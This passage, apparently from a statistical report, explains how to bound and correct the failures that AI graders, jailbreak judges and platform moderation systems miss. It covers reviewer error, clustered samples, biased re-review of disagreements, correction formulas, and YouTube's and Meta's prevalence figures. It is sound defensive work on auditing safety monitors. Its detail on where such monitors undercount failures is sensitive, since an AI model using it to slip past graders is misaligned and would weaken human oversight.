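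Kaur also calculates when clean results stop being useful. If a failure rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 independent tests with no failures are not enough to halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as large. In the running example, 0.0014% and half that rate correspond to 14 and seven missed failures. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence, including tests that are much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than a safe one. The nearest equivalent for audits is to sample more heavily where the grader's scores suggest failures, which a later section covers.

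### When the number of caught failures is also uncertain

The calculations so far treat the 800 caught failures as a known number, because experts reviewed all 1,000 flagged outputs. If they had reviewed only a random 200 and confirmed 160 as failures, the estimate would still be 800, but the true number could be lower, which would make recall lower too.

A simple way to combine the two uncertainties is to split the 5% error allowance between them. The auditor calculates a lower bound on caught failures that has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and an upper bound on missed failures that also has a 2.5% chance. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 5%, so the lower bound on recall has 95% confidence:

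recall ≥ lower bound on caught ÷ (lower bound on caught + upper bound on missed)

With 160 of 200 confirmed, the lower bound on caught failures is about 740. The upper bound on missed failures, after 15,000 audits that found none, rises from 200 to 246 because the smaller error allowance changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. Recall is at least 740 ÷ (740 + 246), or 75%, compared with 80% when the auditor knew the number caught.

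The 5% error allowance need not be split evenly. Allowing 1% for the caught failures and 4% for the missed ones raises the bound to about 77%. The auditor has to choose the split before seeing the results, because choosing whichever split gives the highest bound afterwards would raise the true error rate above 5%.

Reviewing the other 800 flagged outputs would be a better use of time than enlarging the audit. It would restore the bound of 80% if the number of confirmed failures turned out to be 800. With the even split, the auditor would need about 4,900 more clean unflagged outputs to reach the same bound by enlarging the audit.

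The simulation method Webber recommends, described in the previous section, combines the two uncertainties without splitting the allowance and usually gives a tighter result. But he designed it to be right at the stated rate on average, and he tested only two-sided intervals. He notes that one-sided bounds are harder to get right because an error at one end cannot offset an error at the other. He recommends an exact method for anyone who needs guaranteed coverage.

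### Reviewer error at low base rates

The first section described a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as a failure. In a sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs, this reviewer would report about 15 false finds and three true ones. The 18 finds would give an estimate of about 1,200 missed failures instead of 200, and the auditor could certify a recall of only 31%. A larger sample does not help, because false finds increase in the same proportion as true ones.

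Doctors have the same difficulty with screening tests for very rare diseases. James Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculate that her result would be certain to be right if the test never gave false positives, but would have only a 4.9% chance of being right if it gave one false positive in 13,000.

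The auditor could subtract the expected number of false finds. The 18 finds are 0.12% of the sample, and subtracting a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves the correct elusion rate of 0.02%. But if the reviewer's true false-positive rate were 0.08%, subtracting 0.1% would give an estimated elusion rate of zero on average. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 outputs already known to be harmless, more than six times as many as the audit itself.

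Using a cautious upper bound on the false-positive rate would make matters worse, because the auditor would subtract too many finds and report too few missed failures. Winkler and colleagues describe the same problem in the case of Smith's daughter. Taking the 95% upper bound as the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at only 1.8%, while the average of their posterior distribution gave 5.3%.

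Having a second expert recheck every find, as suggested earlier, adds only 18 reviews to 15,000. If the second expert made independent mistakes at the same rate, almost no false finds would survive. But the outputs that misled the first reviewer are probably harder than average, so the second expert may get some of them wrong too. Even if the second expert confirmed one false find in ten, only one or two of the 15 would remain. Mixing the finds with outputs that the first reviewer passed would keep the second expert from knowing which ones the first reviewer had marked as failures.

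This second review, or adjudication, can also remove real failures from the count. If the second expert wrongly dismissed one of the three, the estimated number of missed failures would fall from 200 to 133. It is therefore worth sending disagreements to a third expert or having the two experts discuss them.

Adjudication cannot find failures that the first reviewer overlooked, but the auditor can allow for them by dividing the upper bound on missed failures by the share that the reviewer recognises. If a perfect reviewer would need 15,000 clean audits to support a claim, a reviewer who recognises 80% of missed failures would need about 18,700 to support the same claim, and one who recognises half would need 30,000.

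The share of failures that a reviewer recognises is difficult to measure. An auditor could plant known failures in the sample and count how many the reviewer reports, but the grader caught most known failures, and those may be easier to recognise than the ones it missed. A second expert could instead reread outputs that the first reviewer passed. But at the rates in this example, a reviewer who recognises 80% of failures would overlook an average of less than one failure in the whole sample of 15,000, so rereading a small part of it would almost certainly find no missed failures.

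### Near-duplicate outputs

AI outputs often come in groups, as when one user sends the same prompt hundreds of times or an agent repeats a mistake throughout a conversation. The bound for a fixed pool still holds if the auditor draws individual outputs from it at random. Even if the 200 missed failures were copies of a single answer, each copy would have the same chance of selection, and a sample of 15,000 would miss all of them only 5% of the time.

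Groups do matter if the auditor draws whole conversations, which are often easier to review because the expert reads the context only once. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (outputs per group − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the labels of outputs in the same group. It is 0 if one output's label gives no information about the others, and 1 if all the outputs in a group have the same label. The effective sample size is the number of audits divided by the design effect.

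Suppose the auditor draws 1,500 conversations of 10 outputs each and finds no failures in the 15,000 outputs.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound on missed failures | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15,000 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 10,300 | 290 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2,700 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 29% |

A clean sample provides no information about ρ, because every label is the same. The auditor could estimate ρ from the flagged conversations if missed failures cluster in the same way as caught ones. It is safest to assume that ρ is 1 and treat each conversation as a single observation.

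Groups also matter when a developer uses the audit to predict how the grader will perform on future outputs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* bounds a detector's false-alarm rate in future use, and it warns that documents with the same author or related prompts may not be independent. Suppose all 200 missed failures came from one customer's prompt template. A random sample of this month's outputs would still give a valid bound for this month. But next month that customer might use the template ten times as often or stop using it, and either change could move the miss rate well outside the confidence interval.

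## Human audits of language-model graders

Researchers who use a language model as a grader usually compare some of its labels with human ones. What they learn about missed failures depends on which outputs the humans read.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily attackers can jailbreak leading AI models, or get them to answer dangerous requests they should refuse. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contains. It flags a response as a successful jailbreak only if the scores reach 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. Because a response must meet all three thresholds, the rule favours precision over recall.

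To check the grader, five members of the researchers' red team labeled 600 responses. Their labels differed from the grader's on 84. Reviewers then re-read all 84 without seeing either label.

| | First labels | After re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the grader missed | 74 | 58 |
| False alarms | 10 | 8 |
| True jailbreaks in the sample | 260 | 246 |
| Miss rate | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Share of harmless responses flagged | 2.9% | 2.3% |
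| Agreement with the grader | 86.0% | 89.0% |

The second reading mattered most where jailbreaks were rare. Of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, five were first labeled as jailbreaks, and the grader had flagged none of them. When reviewers read the five again, they did not confirm any as jailbreaks.

The published 23.6% is the raw ratio of 58 misses to 246 true jailbreaks, without weights for flagged and unflagged responses, so it is not the grader's miss rate across all attempts. All the confirmed misses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that attackers often broke. For these models, the researchers balanced the sample between flagged and unflagged responses. Of the 206 unflagged responses, 58 were misses, an elusion rate of 28%. Of the 194 flagged responses, 188 were true jailbreaks. If those rates held for every attempt on the two models, the miss rate would be about 23% with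 half the attempts flagged and about 72% with a tenth flagged.

Misses on this scale can affect the leaderboard, which counts a jailbreak as universal if the grader flags at least 75% of the responses it produces in one subject area. In biology, the grader missed a third of the true jailbreaks in the sample. If its misses fell evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either of the two vulnerable models in the final results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts found ten for the older Grok 4.3, so the misses cannot have been completely even. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the comparison between models still holds because the grader's error rates were similar across models. That argument does not extend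 to comparisons between subject areas, where miss rates ranged from 11% to 33%.

### Errors that the grader and the human share

Reviewers re-read the 84 responses on which the grader and the first label disagreed, but not the 516 on which they agreed, including 330 rated harmless both times. If 5% of those 330 were jailbreaks, the grader would have missed about 74 of 262 jailbreaks, or 28%, and the improvement from re-reading would disappear.

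Epidemiologists call it discrepant analysis when reviewers re-read only the cases where the label and the test disagree, and it is a known source of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. Because reviewers see only disagreements, they can change a label only to match the test. In the leaderboard study, reviewers changed 18 human labels, all to match the grader.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) show how large the bias can be in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They used the same language model as two judges of harm by an AI agent. One judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message, and the other inspected the files and settings the agent left behind. An independent check, either human labels or a separate inspection of the system, confirmed 127 harms on which both judges had given a verdict.

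| | Record judge caught it | Record judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge caught it | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

If a human had reviewed only the 43 harms on which the judges disagreed and accepted every verdict they shared, the human would have counted 109 harms and missed the 18 that both judges missed. The record judge's recall would have appeared to be 70% instead of 60%, and the state judge's 91% instead of 78%.

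The human also could not have worked out the number of shared misses from the disagreements. If the two judges had erred independently, as Walter and Irwig assumed their X-ray readers did, there would have been about five shared misses (33 × 10 ÷ 66). The actual number was more than three times as high, even though the judges read different evidence.

The remedy is to re-read a random sample of the agreements, shuffled in with the disagreements. If reviewers in the leaderboard study had re-read a random 100 of the 330 responses agreed to be harmless and found no jailbreaks, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 330 were jailbreaks. That would limit the miss rate in the study's sample to 26%.

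### Correcting one side of the grader's labels

Re-reading can also mislead when it covers only the outputs that a grader rejected. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a question into a database query. The usual grader runs the model's query and the benchmark's reference query on one database and accepts the answer if the results match. Two different queries can return the same result by coincidence, so a stricter grader repeats the comparison on dozens of databases.

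The system in the study declined to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to 10% of questions. By the stricter grader's labels, the rate of wrong answers was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than by the usual grader's. The researchers then had an AI reviewer examine every answer the stricter grader had rejected. The reviewer judged only 35% of them to be real errors and attributed most of the rest to ambiguous questions or faults in the benchmark. With those labels corrected, the usual grader seemed instead to overstate the error rate for every model.

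That reversal came from correcting only the grader's rejections, which can remove errors from the count but cannot add the wrong answers that the grader accepted. Two database experts judged both accepted and rejected answers from two models, without seeing either grader's verdict, and found errors in both groups.

| | Model 1 (XiYan-32B) | Model 2 (Kwai-32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers that were wrong | 36.8% | 36.3% |
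| Accepted answers that were wrong | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Questions answered wrongly, with a 10% target | 20.0% | 17.2% |

By the experts' labels, the usual grader had understated the error rate after all.

Liu and colleagues also used a control group to test the AI reviewer's claim that many of the benchmark's reference queries were defective. The experts, again blinded, found defects in 54.8% of the questions the reviewer had flagged and in 20.0% of the controls. The flags were therefore informative but far from complete. An audit of the flagged questions alone would have established only that the flags were informative. However, the controls do not represent all the other questions. A weighted estimate put the defect rate across the whole benchmark at 17.5%, lower than in either group, so some of the remaining questions must have had a lower defect rate than the controls.

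### An audit of both columns

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited both the postings a grader flagged and the ones it didn't, from the start. The grader, a small language model called Qwen-2.5, labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not so that an economist could estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings it flagged were remote according to their text, but it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote.

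Farahat sorted the postings into ten bands by how likely the model was to flag similar jobs, and sampled flagged and unflagged postings from every band. The 650 audited postings contained 73 misses and 14 false positives, or about five misses for each false positive. After weighting, the ratio was about 21 to one, because each unflagged posting in the audit represented many more postings than each flagged one did.

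Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the regression coefficient for the pay gap, with a 90% interval from 57% to 99%. In a simple count, false positives and misses offset each other, but a regression is also sensitive to which items the model missed. Qwen-2.5 tended to overlook long postings that mentioned remote work only once, and those jobs paid more. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but reassigned them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. A developer who uses a grader's labels to compare failures by severity or by the users affected faces the same problem.

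The audit also showed that the gold standard was unreliable. Of the postings that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, 86% did describe remote jobs, but the employer had not ticked the box. Farahat had a person and a second language model judge the text instead, with the salary hidden. If the person cannot read everything, they read all the postings that the model reader marked as remote or ambiguous, all those where its label differed from the employer's field, and a random sample of the rest. The protocol then uses the share of the model reader's labels that the person overturns in the random sample to correct for the postings that no person read. This check can catch mistakes that both language models made.

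### Two ways to correct a count

Once an audit has measured a grader's errors, an analyst can use them to correct its count for the whole pool. The older method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, starts from the fact that flags include caught failures and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

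true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same form as the estimator that Alonzo and Pepe recommend for disease surveys. The grader's label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, serves as the prediction:

true rate = flagged share of the pool + average of (human label − grader label) in a random audit

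Suppose a grader flags 7,000 of 100,000 outputs, and experts review a random 1,000 with these results:

| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 24 | 916 | 940 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 48 ÷ 72, or 66.7%, and specificity is 916 ÷ 928, or 98.7%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.07 + 0.987 − 1) ÷ (0.667 + 0.987 − 1), or 8.7%. Prediction-powered inference adds the average difference between the experts' and the grader's labels to 7%. The experts found 72 failures and the grader flagged 60, an average difference of 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate is 8.2%.

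| Method | Estimated failures | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 7,200 | 0.82 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8,730 | 0.91 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8,200 | 0.60 |
| Tenenbein's estimator | 7,970 | 0.57 |

The estimates differ because they correct differently for a chance shortfall of flagged outputs in the audit, 6% instead of 7%. The audit-only estimate of 7.2% makes no correction. Prediction-powered inference adds exactly one percentage point to it, Rogan-Gladen adds 1.5, and Tenenbein's estimator adds 0.8, the correction that minimises variance in large samples. Rogan-Gladen overcorrects, so in this example it is less precise than ignoring the grader. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference estimate the best multiple of the shortfall from the data, but Choi and colleagues caution that estimating it from few labels adds uncertainty.

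*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends an interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate that allows for error in the measured sensitivity and specificity. The method adds a few imaginary observations to each count so that the interval keeps some width even when a count is zero. For this dataset, the interval runs from 7.0% to 10.6%. Running the grader on more outputs would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from measuring sensitivity on 72 failures.

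### When the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a wrong estimate if the grader's sensitivity in use differs from the figure in the calculation. If the developer in the example had taken a sensitivity of 90% from a benchmark of obvious failures, the estimate would have been 6,430 failures instead of 8,730. A change in the mix of requests can have a similar effect. In the leaderboard sample, the grader caught 89% of cyber jailbreaks and 67% of biology ones. If traffic moved from cyber to biology, an estimate that still used the cyber figure would be about a quarter too low.

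The studies described here used benchmarks, simulated attacks and archived job postings rather than live traffic from a deployed product, so a developer cannot assume that their error rates apply to its own outputs.

When failures are rare, specificity is the bigger problem. In the running example, a grader flags 1,000 of a million outputs, and the true number of failures is also 1,000. Suppose the developer knows that sensitivity is 80% and measures specificity on 1,000 harmless benchmark outputs. If the grader raises no false alarms on them, the formula gives 1,250 failures. If it raises one, the formula gives zero, and if it raises two, the result is negative.

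Prediction-powered inference doesn't rely on error rates measured on other data, but its audit must be a random sample from the pool, or the analyst must weight it to match. Suppose the 1,000 audited outputs in the worked example had come from a calibration set that was half failures. The grader would have flagged about 34% of them, so the average difference between the human and grader labels would have been 16 points. Adding that to the 7% flagged in the pool would give 23,000 failures, almost three times the true number.

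The Rogan-Gladen formula would still work on that set, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common failures are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents this as its method's main advantage: the estimate remains unbiased when the calibration and test data have different distributions. That can be true only if the grader catches the same share of failures in both. The claim also does not cover a calibration set balanced by the grader's own verdicts, like the leaderboard's, because balancing it that way creates verification bias.

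A different failure occurs when the human and the grader never disagree in a random audit. In the first section's batch of a million outputs, with 3,000 failures and about 2,600 flags, a random audit of 1,000 would contain no misses or false alarms about 45% of the time. The normal interval would then shrink to a single number, 2,600, as it did for recall in an earlier section. By the rule of three, the unflagged outputs could still contain about 3,000 missed failures. Farahat's method for planning a second round of audits guards against this false certainty. If the first round finds no errors in a stratum, the method assumes an error rate of 3 ÷ *n* there, so the stratum still receives further reviews.

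### When a grader saves human work

Choi and colleagues asked when it is better to spend human labels on measuring a grader's error rates than on auditing outputs directly. They had eight language models judge one another's multiple-choice answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. For each pair, they compared how many human labels a Rogan-Gladen estimate and a simple random audit would need to reach the same precision. Using the grader saved labels in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a test of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

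An accurate judge could still increase the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit would need 1.45 times as many labels as one using the judge. Running the judge also costs money, so even in the six pairs where it reduced the number of labels, it was worth using only if a human label cost more than a certain amount, ranging from about $0.09 in the best pair to $21.55 in the worst.

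These results apply to the Rogan-Gladen method with a separate calibration set. If the experts review a random sample of the outputs that the grader labeled, and the grader's labels cost nothing extra, Tenenbein's estimator is never less precise than the audit alone in large samples. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form helps when the human and the grader disagree on a smaller share of outputs than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, the disagreement is 16% and *p*(1 − *p*) is 15.7%, so the method would be about as precise as the audit alone.

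A developer can also use a model's stated confidence to organise a direct audit. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers with 200 human labels. Dividing the labels among confidence bands in proportion to each band's size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large bands.

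Graders can save many more reviews when failures are rare. For the running example, the table shows how many reviews each method needs for a standard error of 200 failures, which is 20% of the 1,000 true failures.

| Method | Human reviews |
|---|---|
| Random audit without the grader | 25,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random audit | 14,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random audit | 10,000 |
| Tenenbein's estimator, random audit | 9,000 |
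| All flagged outputs and a random sample of unflagged ones | 6,000 |

A calibration set with the ideal mix of failures and harmless outputs would cut the Rogan-Gladen figure to about 8,300, according to the formula that Choi and colleagues use. But that set would need about 230 true failures, and finding them by random sampling would mean reading about 230,000 outputs. Taking them from the flagged outputs would be circular, because the grader has caught every failure there and its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Choi and colleagues leave the effort of finding these failures out of their comparison.

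The last row shows the stratified design from the section on medical screening, with 5,000 reviews of unflagged outputs. Those outputs would contain only one missed failure on average, so the auditor should use the standard error for planning and report the exact bounds from the previous section.

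## Prevalence sampling on social media: YouTube and Meta

YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, run their audits on live traffic, unlike the studies in the previous section. Both companies use automated systems to remove content that breaks their rules. To estimate how much of it people still see, they sample views, have reviewers label the content, and publish the share of views that were of violating content. YouTube calls this share the violative view rate, and Meta calls it prevalence. The share is lower than the base rate defined in the first section, because the companies remove much of the violating content before anyone sees it.

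### How the companies sample views

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes YouTube's sampling plan. Google, which owns YouTube, commissioned and paid for the review. A classifier scores videos by how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four strata by score and puts views of videos with no score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. Each day it samples thousands of views and adjusts the number from each stratum, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

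Barnett illustrates the plan with a hypothetical day on which reviewers label 4,000 views:

| Stratum | Share of all views | Share that break the rules | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The overall rate is 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need nearly 7,000 views to be as precise. If every day of a 91-day quarter were sampled this way, the quarterly margin of error would be about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published for early 2021. A fifth of the violating views are in the lowest-risk stratum, so YouTube cannot leave that stratum out of the sample.

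The rate has fallen by almost 90% since YouTube began measuring it, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, and most of the fall came in the first year.

| Quarter | Violative view rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| Q4 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q4 2022 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 cover only the last 28 days of each quarter. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, but it includes livestreams once they have become ordinary videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

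Meta estimates prevalence separately for each kind of violation. Its reviewers judge the whole post, even if the viewer saw only part of it. Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily in places where the violation is more likely, for example in Groups instead of the main feed. The measure covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages.

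Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as stable in most categories, with these exceptions:

| | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the increases to real-world events and the decrease to language models that catch violations its other systems missed. Facebook (2021) reported that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half over a longer period.

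The published intervals cover sampling error but not labeling error, which can be larger. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an example from late 2025, when the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample. The two intervals do not overlap, although users may have seen no more nudity than before. Google acknowledges that its intervals also exclude reviewer error. If YouTube's reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, they would more than double the measured rate for late 2024.

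In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same posts as the models that remove content, measured prevalence will fall without any change in what people see.

### Counting views instead of posts

A prevalence figure is close to an elusion rate in which each missed post is weighted by its views, but it also includes views of violating posts before the company removed them. A grader that flagged every violating post an hour after publication would have an elusion rate of zero, but prevalence would still include the views from that hour.

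Facebook (2019) argued for counting views because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts get far more views than the rest. Suppose a platform leaves up a million posts, of which 200 break the rules, and the million posts receive 100 million views. The elusion rate is 0.02%, but prevalence depends on how many of the views went to those 200 posts.

| Views of the 200 violating posts | Total violating views | Share of posts | Share of views |
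|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 2,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 100 each | 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 500,000 for one, 10 each for the rest | 501,990 | 0.02% | 0.50% |

In the last row, catching the one popular post would leave the elusion rate almost unchanged but reduce prevalence from 0.50% to 0.002%.

Views of real violating videos are just as uneven. Google reports that YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos in one quarter. About 80% of them had ten views or fewer at removal, and together these had at most 24 million views. The 1.3% with more than 10,000 views had at least 1.2 billion views together.

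Counting every view equally is a rough measure of harm. Meta explicitly assumes that harm is proportional to views, so a view of a bloody photograph counts as much as a view of a post inciting murder if both break the rules. CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed* notes that 30 seconds of watching counts as much as 30 minutes, and that a view counts even if the person stopped before the violation appeared.

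### Upper limits for the rarest violations

For some violations, Meta finds too few examples in its samples to estimate prevalence and publishes only a 95% upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or at most four views in 10,000. By the rule of three, a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit.

The true rate could be far below the upper limit. If one view in a million contained terrorist propaganda, a sample of 100,000 views would contain none about 90% of the time. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 96 million reviews. If a sample twice as large also contained no violations, the upper limit would halve, even if nothing had changed on the platform. Meta cautions that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point in these limits may not be significant.

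Random samples are also poor at finding rare but severe violations. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram, which had reached over 29,000 people. Suppose each person saw one ad once, and users of the two platforms viewed a trillion items over the same period. A random sample of a million views would then have about a 3% chance of including at least one of the ads. As in *Deal Genius*, a targeted search found what a random sample would probably have missed.

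Meta had removed about half of the ads by September 1 and removed the rest after the group shared its findings. A spokesman said Meta does not tolerate child exploitation, whether real or AI-generated, and that it keeps improving its detection because offenders change their tactics.

### Why the proactive rate is not recall

Companies also publish the proactive rate, a much more flattering figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them proactively.

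It is easy to read this as Meta catching 97% of such content. But the denominator includes only content that Meta acted on, so content that it never found cannot lower the rate. In this example, automated systems find the same 970 violating posts on four platforms:

| | Removed after user reports | Never removed | Proactive rate | Recall of automated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 30 | 0 | 97% | 97% |
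| Platform B | 30 | 1,000 | 97% | 49% |
| Platform C | 30 | 9,000 | 97% | 10% |
| Platform D | 10 | 9,020 | 99% | 10% |

Platform D has the highest proactive rate because it removed fewer of the posts its automated systems missed. A company could therefore raise its rate by making posts harder to report or by rejecting more reports. Users also leave many violations unreported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes Pinterest's system, notes that some people do not report harmful content because they were looking for it.

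YouTube has described a similar figure as if it were recall. In 2021, YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* claimed that automated flagging detected "94% of all violative content on YouTube". The 94% was probably the share of removed videos that automated systems had flagged first, which YouTube reports every quarter. In April–June 2026 that share was almost 99%, based on the counts in Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026). The NZ Herald repeated the 94% and said computers caught these videos before anyone viewed them, but YouTube had claimed only that it removed 75% before they reached ten views.

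Facebook rejected this reading in 2021, when critics questioned its record on hate speech. It said that its proactive rate of over 97% "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and that prevalence was the more important measure.

Prevalence includes missed content, but it does not give recall. To calculate recall weighted by views, Meta would need to know how many views the removed posts would have received if it had left them up, and nobody can observe that. If people saw violating posts a million times, recall would be 90% if removals prevented nine million more views, but only 50% if they prevented one million.

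The rate can therefore fall even if detection has not improved. People may upload fewer violating videos or watch more harmless ones. If harmless views doubled while violating views stayed the same, the violative view rate would fall by about half. CNET objected in 2021 that YouTube does not disclose its total views, so outsiders cannot convert the rate into a number of violating views. A YouTube manager replied that a percentage gives a better sense of how significant the problem is for the platform as a whole.

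### Outside reviews and changes to the rules

Outsiders have checked the companies' methods more closely than the labels their reviewers assign. Barnett judged YouTube's sampling statistically sound, but he did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data or code. (His conclusion puts the violative view rate at about 0.01%, but his table gives 0.18% for the latest quarter.) An independent review of Facebook's measures in 2019 recommended publishing more detail, such as prevalence by region. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook accepted some of the recommendations but called a few infeasible because of how its reviewers work.

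The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. Article 15 requires indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and Article 42 requires a breakdown by official EU language. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers YouTube under these provisions. The Act does not define the error rate or require a prevalence figure. An error rate calculated only from removed content, for example by counting successful appeals, reflects precision but not misses.

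The Act also requires yearly independent audits of whether platforms meet its obligations. Google (2025) reports that its auditor found compliance with 94% of the obligations it examined but still had to give a "negative" overall opinion, because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. Google objects that this all-or-nothing standard obscures how well each service complies. A platform could pass every part of such an audit and still miss a lot of violating content.

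A more basic objection is that the companies write the rules reviewers use to label the sample. *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*, a news article about the 2021 launch, points out that the rate depends on what YouTube believes it should remove, and that YouTube allows some troubling videos to stay up. Suppose 0.10% of views break a platform's rules, and the platform drops the rules that account for 40% of those views. Prevalence immediately falls to 0.06%, though people see the same content. They may then see more of it, because the platform no longer removes it. Stricter rules raise the rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a tougher gambling policy in early 2025 slightly raised the violative view rate.

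In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program and lifted some restrictions on speech. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that moderation had made too many mistakes (Fox Business, *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, 2026). The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, later reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 19 of them. The other 234 would not have counted in Instagram's proactive rate. They might not have counted in prevalence either, because the ADL's definition of extremism may be broader than Meta's. The ADL also chose the items itself, so they do not show how common such content is. Meta replied that its commitment to fighting antisemitism had not changed.

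Meta defends its new approach by emphasising that it now removes less content by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that US enforcement mistakes fell by more than 75%. Meta has since started publishing its precision, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta can cite these figures against the complaint that it removes too much, but a platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, and it will then miss more of the others.

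### What an AI developer could publish

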